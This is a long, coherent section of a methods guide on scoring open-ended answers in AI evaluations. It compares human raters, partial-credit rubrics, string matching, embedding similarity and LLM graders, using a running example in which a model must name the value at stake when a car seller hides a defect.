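Suppose test makers tell two raters to accept only the word "honesty". In the earlier example, where 25 of the 60 correct responses consisted of that word, the raters would agree on all 100 responses, giving a kappa of 1, but their sensitivity would be only 42%, the same as for an exact comparison. If the instructions were "accept any wording that means honesty", the raters would probably agree less often, but more of their verdicts would be right.

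The rate at which two raters disagree gives a minimum for their average error rate. If each answer has one right verdict and the raters disagree on 20% of answers, at least one of them is wrong each time they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 10%. It could be much higher, because both raters can make the same mistake on answers where they agree.

The alternative annotator test has the same limitation. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical scores, a grader that always gives the majority verdict gets the best possible result on their measure. If most raters wrongly reject "candour", that grader will reject it too.

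Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found high agreement on a faulty scale. Nine language models rated social media comments on ten questions about hate speech. On the question about violence, their alpha was 0.758, which many researchers would consider good. But a many-facet Rasch model showed that the response options did not work in order. Moving a rater from "agree" to "strongly agree" should take a more hateful comment than moving one from a lower option to "agree", and the steps on this question did not follow this pattern.

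### Collecting and reporting human verdicts

Raters should not see each other's scores, the LLM grader's verdict or the name of the model that wrote the answer. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) took a similar precaution in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, where five annotators validated pairs of short phrases about moral and other norms without knowing which category each pair belonged to. Before collecting ratings, the researchers decided to keep a pair only if at least four of the five annotators made the intended judgements, and 227 of 242 pairs met this and their other conditions. Showing answers in a random order and repeating a few later also helps to detect drift.

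A third person can settle disagreements, preferably using a rule for near misses and double answers that the test makers wrote beforehand. Researchers should calculate agreement from the original scores, because settling removes the disagreements. Even specialists' original scores may differ considerably. In *PanCanBench*, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) report a kappa of 0.518 between two oncology fellows who applied the same rubric criteria.

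The full table of paired verdicts is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can use it to calculate any coefficient and see the base rate. James also recommends confidence intervals. For the 100 invented answers at the start of this section, kappa is 0.59, with an interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.75. Reporting synonyms, paraphrases and near misses separately also helps. If most disagreements concern near misses such as "integrity", the test makers need to clarify the rule, which adding raters will not do.

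To check validity, evaluators can include some answers they have already scored, such as "truthfulness" and "loyalty" in the car seller example. If the raters all reject "truthfulness", their rule is too narrow, even though they agree.

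## Experiments on rubrics and partial credit

Giving partial credit to near misses such as "integrity" requires a rule for which answers earn credit and how much. Experiments with rubrics have tested several such rules, mostly on exam answers and long reports.

### Ways of giving partial credit

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes *holistic* rubrics, which require one overall judgement, from *analytic* rubrics, which score several qualities separately. *Atomic* rubrics go further and reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question.

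The simplest form of partial credit is an ordered scale, such as 0, 0.5 and 1. Yes-or-no criteria can also produce scores between 0 and 1 if each has a weight and the grader adds them up. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, use this formula:

score = Σ wᵢmᵢ / (sum of the positive weights)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, from −5 to +5, and mᵢ is 1 if the response satisfies the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A criterion with a negative weight describes an error, so a response that makes the error loses points.

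Two invented rules for the car seller example show how much the choice of rule matters. The ordered scale gives 1 for any wording of "honesty", 0.5 for a single broader value that includes it, and 0 for everything else, including double answers. The weighted rule gives +3 if the response expresses honesty, +1 if it names a value that includes telling the truth, and −1 if it names one that doesn't.

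| Response | Ordered scale | Weighted criteria |
|---|---|---|
| "truthfulness" | 1 | (3 + 1)/4 = 1 |
| "not misleading people" | 1 | (3 + 1)/4 = 1 |
| "integrity" | 0.5 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| "honesty or fairness" | 0 | (3 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.75 |
| "loyalty" | 0 | −1/4 = −0.25 |

"Integrity" scores higher than the hedge on the ordered scale but lower under the weighted rule. The weighted rule also rewards hedging. A model that can always include honesty in a list of values scores 0.75, so naming a single value gives a higher expected score only if the model is more than 80% sure of it. Raising the penalty from −1 to −3 lowers that threshold to 57%.

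"Loyalty" scores less than a blank answer, which discourages guessing. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, uses a similar formula but cuts scores off at 0 and 1, so "loyalty" and a blank answer would both get 0.

### Two levels or three

Sharma and colleagues studied deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports. Experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 tasks. Nine annotators and three LLM graders then judged whether reports from three agents satisfied each criterion fully, partially or not at all.

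The researchers measured agreement between the grader and the human with *macro F1*, the plain average of the F1 scores for each verdict. A verdict's F1 combines the share of the grader's uses of it that match the human's with the share of the human's uses that the grader matches. Macro F1 was 0.53 to 0.57 with three levels and 0.72 to 0.76 with two. Sharma and colleagues concluded that partial credit "introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power".

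But they produced the two-level verdicts by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". This raises agreement automatically, because a person who chose "partially" and a grader who chose "not" now agree. Here are 100 invented pairs of verdicts:

| | Grader: fully | Grader: partially | Grader: not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: fully | 38 | 9 | 3 |
| Human: partially | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Human: not | 5 | 7 | 18 |

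Macro F1 for this table is 0.56. Merging the last two levels raises it to 0.74, even though the underlying judgments are the same. Merging could therefore explain the whole gap in the real data, although an example with invented numbers can't prove that it does. A fairer experiment would collect new two-level verdicts from people and graders.

The three-level and two-level scales ranked the three agents in the same order. The agents scored 68%, 66% and 57% on three levels, and 62%, 60% and 49% on two. Three agents are too few to show whether the middle level helps to tell systems apart.

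Scores can be uninformative even when agreement is high. Suppose two models each fully satisfy 10 of 20 criteria, and one also partially satisfies the other 10. Two-level scoring gives both models 50%, while three-level scoring gives them 50% and 75%. If the grader often confuses "partially" with "not", the three-level scores are noisier, but they can still reflect a real difference that two-level scoring hides.

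Using fewer levels doesn't always increase agreement. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that people and LLM graders agreed best on a scale from 0 to 5 across all tasks combined, although results differed between benchmarks. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike F1, penalises large differences more than small ones. The choice of measure matters because graders often miss by one step. Rao and Callison-Burch tested an LLM grader on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations using four ordered scales. It matched the reference level 38 to 58% of the time, but was within one step 85 to 93% of the time. A language model had also written the reference labels, so these figures don't measure agreement with people.

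The wording of the criteria affected agreement too. In Sharma and colleagues' study, adding short examples to each criterion raised macro F1 by 1 to 4 percentage points. When a language model expanded the criteria with its own qualifiers and examples, macro F1 fell by 15 to 22 points.

### When "partially" is a criterion of its own

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested an LLM grader on chemistry exams that teaching assistants had marked. On one question, students had to explain why each successive electron takes more energy to remove from silicon. The question's rubric had separate yes-or-no criteria for a full explanation of a key relationship, worth about 2 points, and a partial one, worth about 1.

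The grader agreed with the human on only 5 of 32 answers on the "partially explains" criterion, with a kappa of −0.385, which is worse than chance. Rao and Callison-Burch report that the grader tended to give credit for partial explanations where the human had not, which they call a known difficulty with partial credit.

The rubric may be part of the problem. The highest total that any student reached was 7.9 points, the sum of all the criteria except "partially explains". The human markers therefore seem to have treated partial and full explanation as alternatives, so that a full explanation earned 2 points and not 3. The grader judged each criterion in a separate call and may have awarded all 3 points, because a full explanation also literally satisfies "partially explains" and the rubric did not state that the two criteria were alternatives. A single criterion with three levels would avoid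 the problem, as would the wording "partially but not fully explains".

### Half-right answers

Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, examined where on the scoring scale graders make mistakes. High-school students in Israel explained how smoking and anaemia make exercise harder, and an expert scored each explanation on ten yes-or-no criteria. For 152 answers per question, the researchers then counted how many of the expert's ten verdicts another rater would change.

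On the smoking question, GPT-5.2, given ten scored examples for each criterion, differed from the expert on an average of 0.1 criteria for answers that met all ten, 3.0 for answers that met six, and 1.1 for answers that met none. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best LLM grader on the smoking question but by far the worst on the anaemia question, where it made many errors even on answers that met no criteria.

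Half-right answers can be scored consistently. A second human expert differed from the first on at most 0.7 criteria on average at every level of answer quality, though the two had practised with the rubric together and the first had written it. A smaller model trained on 669 scored student responses also did better than the LLM graders in the middle of the range, differing on at most 1.5 criteria. Giving GPT-4o ten examples instead of two reduced its errors.

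Gurin Schleifer and colleagues suggest that very good and very bad answers give clearer signals. A halo effect would produce the same pattern, because a grader that marked all ten criteria alike, based on its overall impression, could be right about every criterion for the best and worst answers but would get about half of them wrong for middling ones. The study covered only two similar questions and used prompts written for GPT-4o, so the size of the effect may differ on other tests.

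In alignment evaluations, a grader's overall accuracy can be misleading. If most answers in the calibration sample are clearly right or clearly wrong, the grader may look reliable but still do badly on the near misses that partial credit is meant for.

### One rubric or many small questions

If graders struggle with complex judgements, it might help to split the task up. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five methods:

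- The *single rubric* method puts the whole rubric into one prompt and asks for one score.
- *Metaprompting* first has a language model rewrite the rubric in more detail.
- The *list-of-items* method asks about each required element separately and adds up the yes-or-no verdicts.
- *Criteria decomposition* splits the rubric into weighted subcriteria.
- *DSPy prompt optimization* uses software to search for a prompt that reduces errors on synthetic answers.

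The researchers measured how far model scores were from human scores on average, as a share of the scale. On HarmBench, which tests whether models carry out harmful requests, GPT-4.1 was off by 10% with the single rubric, 24% with decomposition, 44% with metaprompting and 47% with DSPy. The differences were smaller elsewhere. On school essays, its error was between 13 and 14% with the single rubric, decomposition and metaprompting.

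The list-of-items method did better on a set of 48 biology answers, where some questions had up to 22 required elements. It reduced error for all three smaller models, in one case from 26% to 16%, but slightly increased it for the two larger ones. With so few answers, most of these differences could be due to chance. Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default. They tested only models from 2024 and early 2025. They also tuned the weights for decomposition on synthetic answers, so decomposition's poor results may be due more to those weights than to splitting the rubric.

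The HarmBench scores also show how adding up yes-or-no verdicts can create an apparent middle level. Three people judged each response, and the researchers counted the yes votes to get a score from 0 to 3. They interpret the middle values as partial compliance. But a score of 2 could also mean that the response fully complied and one person missed it, or that the three people used different standards for compliance. In the car seller example, if two of three raters accept "integrity", the score of 0.67 measures how divided the raters are, not how correct the answer is.

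### A strict and a permissive policy

A rubric may not specify how generously to apply it. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six LLM graders score 28 students' answers to a seven-question exam twice, once under a strict policy and once under a permissive one. The strict policy required explicit evidence and complete justification, while the permissive one gave credit for valid ideas despite flaws in notation or presentation.

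Under the permissive policy, all six graders came closer to the human scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error on the exam total fell from 12.7 to 8.0 points, but the correlation between its totals and the human ones also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. This can happen because adding points to nearly every script corrects a general harshness without putting the students in a better order. The drop in correlation may also be due to chance. With 28 students, the 95% confidence interval around 0.58 runs from about 0.26 to 0.78, and for most of the other graders the correlation hardly changed.

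Sapkota and Murshed added the permissive policy after preliminary results showed that the strict one was too harsh. Its lower error is therefore partly a result of fitting it to these particular human scores. The same policy would be too generous for an instructor who marks more strictly.

### True but less specific answers

Answers that are correct but less informative than the reference answer were common in the picture-naming surveys. Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, proposed an early way to score them. They grouped correct answers into sets, ordered from most to least informative, and measured accuracy and informativeness separately. For a question about a location, the order might be "Barbican Centre", "London" and then "UK". They found that standard scoring, which rejects "London" if it isn't on the list of accepted answers, can greatly underestimate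 what models know, especially about rare subjects.

A single partial-credit score can be the same for a model that gives vague but true answers and one that gives specific answers that are often wrong. Keeping the two measures separate makes this difference visible.

The method is harder to apply to values, because people can reasonably disagree about whether integrity includes honesty or is a separate value, whereas the Barbican Centre's location in London is a fact. Some broad answers are also true of almost any case. "A moral value" correctly describes honesty, but a model could give that answer without reading about the car.

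One remedy is to base credit on how far an answer narrows down the possibilities. Suppose a test has 50 cases, of which 20 concern integrity in the broad sense and 10 of those 20 concern honesty. "Honesty" then provides log₂(50/10) = 2.3 bits of information about the case, and "integrity" provides log₂(50/20) = 1.3 bits, so "integrity" would earn 57% of the credit. "A moral value" fits all 50 cases and would earn nothing. The figures depend on which cases the test includes, but with them test makers have a reason for choosing one amount of credit over another.

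### When partial credit is worth its cost

Partial credit adds little unless near misses are common and the evaluation measures how much of a concept a model has grasped, rather than only whether it identified the concept. The middle level also needs a description that raters can apply, such as "names a single broader value that includes honesty", because a label like "partly correct" leaves each rater to decide what it means.

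Evaluators can use a pilot sample to check whether people apply the middle level consistently. If they don't, it is better to report the shares of correct answers, near misses and wrong answers separately, so that readers can see how the result changes with the credit given for a near miss.

Partial credit can decide which model ranks first. Suppose that, on 100 questions, model A gives 60 correct answers and no near misses, while model B gives 50 correct answers and 30 near misses. If a near miss earns c points, A scores 60 and B scores 50 + 30c, so B wins whenever c is more than one third. Someone who sets c after seeing the answers can therefore determine which model wins, perhaps without meaning to.

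The test makers should therefore fix the rule before they see the answers that will count. But Sapkota and Murshed point out that a rubric written before anyone sees real answers may overlook common kinds of partly correct reasoning. A pilot sample also solves this problem, because the test makers can revise the rule on the pilot answers, write down the final version, and apply it unchanged to new ones.

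## String matching and embedding similarity, compared with human verdicts

Once test makers have fixed a rule for near misses and double answers, they need a way to apply it to thousands of responses. The cheapest graders to run are short programs that compare letters, words or numerical summaries of meaning. They finish in seconds or minutes and give the same verdict every time. But their errors are also systematic, so they can favour models that phrase answers one way over models that phrase them another.

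### Comparing letters and words

*Normalised exact match* ignores differences that rarely matter. It usually converts both texts to lower case and deletes punctuation and articles, then accepts a response only if it is identical to a reference answer. In the car seller example, "Honesty." passes, but "truthfulness" and "being honest" fail.

*Token F1* gives credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the response's words that also occur in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference answer's words that also occur in the response. F1 combines the two:

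F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If there are several reference answers, the program keeps the highest score. "Honesty or fairness" has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.5. Some versions also delete common words such as "or", which raises the score to 0.67. With a cut-off of 0.6, the hedge would pass only in the versions that delete these words.

*Containment* accepts any response that contains a reference answer. If the program looks for a run of letters instead of whole words, it accepts "dishonesty" when the reference answer is "honesty". An *alias list* adds reference answers that any of these programs can use.

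| Response (invented) | Exact match | Token F1 | Containment of whole words | Exact match with the aliases "truthfulness" and "candour" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "truthfulness" | reject | 0 | reject | accept |
| "not misleading people" | reject | 0 | reject | reject |
| "integrity" | reject | 0 | reject | reject |
| "loyalty" | reject | 0 | reject | reject |
| "honesty or fairness" | reject | 0.5 | accept | reject |
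| "loyalty, not honesty" | reject | 0.5 | accept | reject |

The last response is wrong, but it gets the same F1 as the hedge and more than either correct answer. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) give real examples in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*. For a question about what is typical of Southern California's weather besides sunny days, the wrong answer "rain" had an F1 of 0.67 against the reference answer "infrequent rain". For a question about sea levels, the equivalent answer "0.5–1.4 m" scored 0 against the reference answer "50–140 cm". F1 is therefore a poor measure of partial credit, even though it runs from 0 to 1.

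Containment rarely produces lenient errors on factual questions. When Wang and colleagues compared string matching with human verdicts, most of its errors were strict, such as missing "8 September 2010" in an answer that gave the date as "September 8, 2010". In the few lenient cases, the response typically negated the reference answer or used it in a different claim. Questions about values may produce more lenient errors, because a model can easily list several values.

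A length limit reduces this risk but may not remove it. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, accept an answer that contains the reference answer if it is at most five times as long as the reference or at most fifteen words longer, whichever allows more words. All other answers need a token F1 of at least 0.8. This is reasonable for their task, which mostly involves finding a phrase in a passage. But for the one-word reference answer "honesty", the limit would be sixteen words, so a model could list sixteen values, including honesty, and earn full marks.

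### Why exact match fails, and what answer keys leave out

Exact match was still the standard grader for factual questions in 2023, when Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues checked its verdicts by hand for 12 systems and 301 questions in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment. With 64 example questions and answers in the prompt, those scores rose to 33.9% and 75.8%. The exact-match score rose far more than the human one, which suggests that the examples mostly taught the model to answer briefly.

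Across all the systems, exact match rejected 493 answers that people accepted. Kamalloo and colleagues sorted these by cause:

- In 50.3% of cases, the answer meant the same as a reference answer. It might be a synonym, a shorter or fuller version of a name, or a sentence with the reference answer inside it.
- In 20.6%, the question asked for a list or had many possible answers, and the reference answers covered only some of them.
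- In 15.0%, the answer was more or less detailed than the reference answer, such as a city instead of a stadium.
- Most of the rest involved ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers.

About a third of the failures therefore came from incomplete answer lists, unclear questions or mistakes in the key, and better recognition of synonyms would not have fixed them. A question about which value is at stake in a moral case can have the same problem if the key lists only "honesty" but "fairness" is also correct.

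Writing the key as a pattern can cover more wordings, such as both "honest" and "honesty". Kamalloo and colleagues tested this on an older set of questions whose keys were patterns. The pattern-based scores were still about 10 points below the human ones on average, but they ranked the systems in the same order, apart from the two versions of InstructGPT.

Adding reference answers can change a score considerably. Alves and Vermeersch found that one model's accuracy was 81% when the grader used all the reference answers for each validation question, about 1.7 on average, but 74% when it used only one. The extra references also made their main method, which predicts whether an answer is correct, seem underconfident, because they had trained it on questions with one reference answer each. Grading the validation answers against a single reference roughly halved its calibration error.

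Answer keys still have gaps. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tested models' knowledge of English and Kiswahili for teaching children to read. A language model wrote the questions, and its prompt asked for spelling, spacing and hyphen variants of each short answer but not for synonyms. Three LLM graders then marked the responses under instructions to reject any synonym not on the list, so the grading was in effect a normalised exact match.

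During development, the researchers noticed that many models kept giving the same valid synonym, which was missing from the answer key. A Kiswahili-speaking literacy expert also edited 10 of the 138 questions that reached the last review, mainly to add valid answers. Each pair of the three LLM graders agreed on at least 97.5% of the short Kiswahili answers, but this agreement could not reveal a missing synonym because all three used the same lists of valid answers.

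### Embedding similarity

An alternative to listing synonyms is to measure how close two texts are in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. *Cosine similarity* measures how nearly two arrows u and v point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two embedding vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The grader accepts a response if its similarity to the reference answer reaches a chosen threshold.

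Embedding models learn largely from the contexts in which words occur. "Honesty" and "truthfulness" occur in similar contexts, so their vectors are close together. But *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), a paper on building a network of Turkish synonyms, explains that opposites such as "hot" and "cold" and members of one category such as "cat" and "dog" also share contexts, so they can appear as similar as true synonyms. "Honesty", "integrity" and "loyalty" also belong to one category, and people often list them together.

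Tests of embedding models distinguish similarity from relatedness. "Car" and "automobile" are similar, while "car" and "road" are only related. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) evaluated seven models on three sets of word pairs. It describes SimLex-999, in which people rated how similar 999 pairs of words were, as the hardest of the three. A grader of value names needs to judge similarity, since "integrity" is related to "honesty" whether or not the rule accepts it.

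A model's internal activations may contain the difference between synonyms and opposites even when cosine similarity does not show it. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) compared cosine similarity with simple classifiers trained on the activations of three language models. Cosine similarity was poor at telling synonyms from opposites, but the classifiers separated opposites even in small models and almost perfectly in a larger one.

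### Negated statements

Negation causes similar errors in whole sentences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. When one of the two sentences was also negated, the similarity rose to 0.98.

Embeddings can still register the word "not". *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied models that embed both images and text, and found that adding "not" to a concept moved its vector by 31% of the vector's length, in a fairly consistent direction. If both vectors have length 1, the cosine similarity is 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95. The similarity score can therefore stay far above most thresholds even when another program could easily detect the shift.

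Some tests also fail to separate the effect of negation from that of word overlap. People usually negate a sentence by adding or changing a word, but restate it by writing a new sentence. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) measured overlap as the share of distinct words in two texts that occur in both. Overlap averaged 0.715 between a sentence and its reversal, but only 0.062 between a sentence and a faithful restatement. Comparing just these two groups makes embeddings look worse than if they ignored negation completely, because the reversals share far more words with the original. A fair test also needs restatements that reuse most of the words and contradictions that use different ones.

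However, the unbalanced comparison is realistic for a grader, because actual responses can have the same imbalance. If the reference answer is "the seller should tell the buyer about the engine", the response "the seller should not tell the buyer about the engine" may well score higher than "he ought to disclose the fault".

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a text encoder on synthetic examples of negation and hedging significantly improved its results on negation tests, while its performance on general tests remained comparable. The choice of embedding model therefore matters, but a model that handles "not" well may still place "integrity" close to "honesty".

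### Choosing a threshold

The invented similarities below show why no threshold may work well, even for a single reference answer.

| Response | Similarity to "honesty" (invented) | Should it count? |
|---|---|---|
| "honesty or fairness" | 0.86 | depends on the rule |
| "truthfulness" | 0.84 | yes |
| "dishonesty" | 0.80 | no |
| "integrity" | 0.76 | open to dispute |
| "loyalty" | 0.62 | no |
| "not misleading people" | 0.55 | yes |

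A threshold of 0.82 avoids accepting "dishonesty" but wrongly rejects the paraphrase. Lowering it to 0.50 accepts the paraphrase, but also everything else in the table. Thresholds between these two trade wrong rejections for wrong acceptances, and none gets all the clear cases right, because the paraphrase scores below two wrong answers.

Thresholds also don't carry over from one embedding model to another. *Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights* (2026) used embeddings to find sentences that express particular story motifs. For each model, the researchers set the threshold halfway between the average similarity scores of correct and wrong matches. These thresholds ranged from 0.25 to 0.77. Even with them, the best ready-made model had an F1 of 0.65, calculated from its verdicts on sentences rather than from shared words.

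The same difficulty can arise between concepts. "Honesty" has many close neighbours among the virtues, so it may need a high threshold. For a value with fewer neighbours, the same threshold could reject good paraphrases without excluding any wrong answers. Evaluators should therefore measure a threshold's sensitivity and specificity on values they did not use to tune it.

### BERTScore and the morals of fables

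*BERTScore* uses a language model to give each word, or part of a word, a vector that depends on its context. It then matches each word in the response to the most similar word in the reference answer and averages these similarities to get precision. It does the same in the other direction to get recall, and combines the two in an F1 score. The texts don't need to share any words, but the method still matches words individually. If the reference answer is "honesty" and the response is "not misleading people", it compares each of the three words with "honesty" separately, although only the whole phrase means the same thing.

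Wang and colleagues used BERTScore with a threshold of 0.5. On one set of factual questions, it agreed with human verdicts 68 to 76% of the time, depending on which system wrote the answers, compared with 80 to 90% for string matching. BERTScore's errors were about evenly split between strict and lenient. Wang and colleagues had put the question in front of both the response and the reference answer, so the two texts always shared many words, which may have contributed to the lenient errors.

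Embedding similarity is particularly weak on short answers. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) found that BERTScore and a trained neural classifier often accepted pairs such as "left" and "right" or "king" and "queen" as equivalent.

*MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) tested BERTScore on more abstract material. Three language models wrote morals for fables, and people rated how well each moral fitted its story. The average ratings were between 3.66 and 3.83 out of 5, and the average BERTScores against the original morals were between 0.22 and 0.29. These averages can't be compared directly, because a BERTScore of 0.29 doesn't mean that an answer is 29% correct. The correlations between BERTScore and the ratings are more informative. They were weak, at 0.28 to 0.35, so differences in BERTScore accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in ratings.

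Part of the gap arises because the raters judged whether a moral fitted the story, not whether it paraphrased the original moral, and a fable can support several lessons. The ratings were also imperfect. For a fable with the moral "Pride goes before destruction", raters often preferred "The proud are often brought low" to "Pride comes before a fall", although all three mean much the same. Marcuzzo and colleagues suspect that the raters compared the morals with each other instead of judging each separately. Still, an evaluation that used BERTScore to decide whether a model had understood a fable would have rejected many answers that the raters found fitting.

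### Answer equivalence and trained classifiers

Token F1, cosine similarity and BERTScore give the same result if the response and the reference answer swap places. Bulian and colleagues argued that a grader should treat the two differently. By their definition, a response is a good replacement for the reference answer if, given the question and its context, it contains at least the same relevant information without adding misleading information or too much unnecessary detail. In the car seller example, "honesty about a known defect" can replace "honesty", but if the longer phrase were the reference answer, "honesty" alone might leave out something important.

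Their raters saw a question, a passage from Wikipedia, the reference answer and a response, and answered up to four yes-or-no questions:

1. Is the response a completely different answer?
2. Would it convey at least the same information, without omitting anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous?
3. Does it remove important information?
4. Does it add misleading or excessive information?

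Raters stopped if they answered "yes" to either of the first two questions. The last two recorded why a partly matching answer had failed, which would also help with near misses. For example, "integrity" arguably loses information, while "honesty or fairness" adds some that may be misleading. An earlier, shorter version of the second question had confused raters, and Bulian and colleagues avoided the word "equivalence" because people interpret it differently. With the final wording, agreement between raters was 0.84 (Krippendorff's alpha). Exact match had rejected every pair, but raters judged 55% of them equivalent.

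The researchers used 9,090 of these rated pairs to train BEM, a classifier built on the small language model BERT. On new pairs, BEM agreed with the raters 90% of the time. Token F1 reached 83% and BERTScore 71% with tuned thresholds, while rejecting every pair would have reached 55%. Giving BEM the question as well as the two answers improved its accuracy slightly, since "secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" only if the question has already mentioned teachers.

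BEM did worse on the longer answers that Kamalloo and colleagues collected. It rejected 217 of the 493 correct answers that exact match had missed. For InstructGPT without examples in the prompt, it accepted at least 18 of the 86 answers that people rejected, typically long statements with unsupported details. Based on these counts, BEM's sensitivity for that model was at most about 80% and its specificity at most 79%. BEM also ranked this version of InstructGPT above the one with examples, the reverse of the human ranking.

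PEDANTS, the classifier that Li and colleagues proposed, is smaller and easier to inspect. It first predicts the type of question, such as "who" or "when", and which of seven marking rules applies. The researchers adapted these rules from quiz competitions, where judges must assess answers quickly and consistently. One rule accepts well-known aliases, and another requires exact dates. PEDANTS then combines its predictions with token F1, precision, recall and word statistics to judge the answer. It can therefore accept "Joseph Biden" for "Joe Biden" and reject "2021" for "Jan 20, 2021", although both pairs have the same token F1.

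PEDANTS does little more than match words when a synonym, such as "chilly" for "cold", did not appear in its training data. Both classifiers were also trained mainly on factual questions, so evaluators would need a new calibration sample before using either to score the names of values.

### Where the cheap methods still help

Exact match works well if the vocabulary is fixed. Test makers can fix it by listing the permitted answers in the prompt, but that turns the test back into multiple choice.

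For open answers, string matching can serve as a first pass that accepts responses but never rejects them. A program accepts every exact match with the key or a checked alias and sends the rest to a person or an LLM grader. In the earlier example of 100 responses, where 25 were just the word "honesty", this would leave 75 to judge. Containment is less safe here because it also accepts hedges and denials. The savings can matter in large evaluations. In 2024, Li and colleagues found that scoring 10,000 answers took about three seconds with exact match, one minute with PEDANTS and five minutes with BERTScore, compared with more than two hours and $120 for GPT-4.

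Similarity scores can also select cases for people to check. When Marcuzzo and colleagues wrote wrong options for their multiple-choice questions, they used word overlap and BERTScore to flag any that came too close to the correct moral. This left about 15% of one type of option and 25% of another for manual review. The scores can still miss cases, but they aren't used to decide what is correct.

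The same approach works for auditing an answer key. Evaluators can collect the rejected answers, group them by embedding similarity and start with those that many models gave, which is how Lelièvre and colleagues noticed the missing synonym. A person must still judge each answer, because models can share a mistake. Checking only frequent answers will also miss a valid word that only one model uses, so the audit should include a random sample of each model's rejected answers. After changing the key, evaluators need to rescore every model.

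## Language models as graders, compared with human verdicts

A language model can recognise paraphrases that nobody listed in advance, such as "not misleading people" for "honesty". This makes LLM graders attractive for scoring open answers, but their errors depend heavily on whether the prompt includes the reference answer.

### Answer matching and judging without a reference answer

In *answer matching*, the grader receives the question, the response and the reference answer, and decides only whether the response means the same as the reference answer. Without a reference answer, the grader has to decide from its own knowledge whether the response is correct. Chandak and colleagues tested both methods with these prompts:

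| | Answer matching | Judging without a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Material in the prompt | question, response and reference answer | question and response |
| Decision | does the response match the reference answer? | is the response correct, to the best of the grader's knowledge? |
| Rule on detail | the response must cover everything in the reference answer, but may be more specific or add other possible answers | the response must answer the question fully and must not be vague |
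| Rule on numbers | within 1% of the reference answer | within 1% of the right answer |
| Output | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

The matching prompt also tells the grader not to assess whether the response is correct. In the car seller example, a grader that followed the prompt exactly would accept "truthfulness" and "not misleading people" and reject "loyalty". It would probably also reject "integrity", because a broader term omits part of what "honesty" means. It would accept the hedge "honesty or fairness", since the prompt allows additional answers. Test makers who don't want to credit hedges would have to change that rule. "Fairness" alone would not match, but a grader without a reference answer might well accept it, because hiding a fault from a buyer is arguably unfair.

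Matching is usually easier, because a grader can recognise a paraphrase of the right answer without being able to answer the question. Chandak and colleagues point out exceptions, such as a question that asks for any network in which two points are a certain distance apart. A program can easily check the distance, but many networks would be correct, and comparing each one with a reference network is hard.

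### Multiple-choice shortcuts

Multiple-choice tests need no grader, but a model can often pick the right option without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone, then tested it on new items. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, it scored 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, it scored 41%, compared with 10% for guessing. It scored 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, which has only two options per question. The makers of TruthfulQA had revised it to remove an earlier shortcut.

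Options written by language models seem to make the problem worse. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and some of the benchmark's questions have obvious clues to the answer. In one biology question, the correct option is much longer than the others. In a question about entropy, the correct option, "0", is the only one without a unit. A model that is also given the question won't necessarily use such clues, but a high score doesn't rule out that it did.

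### How closely matching agrees with the truth

Chandak and colleagues first compared grading methods on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. They chose these problems because a rule-based program can check the answers reliably. The table shows how well each method's verdicts agreed with the program's, measured by Scott's pi.

| Method | Scott's pi |
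|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek v3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| Judging without a reference answer by DeepSeek v3 | 0.72 |
| Asking the model about each option separately | 0.43 |
| Standard multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Taking the option the model finds most probable | 0.07 |

Having a reference answer mattered far more than the size of the grader. Qwen3-1.7B graded much better with a reference answer than DeepSeek v3 did without one, although DeepSeek v3 has about 400 times as many parameters. In standard multiple choice, 85% of the errors gave credit for questions that the model could not answer in free form.

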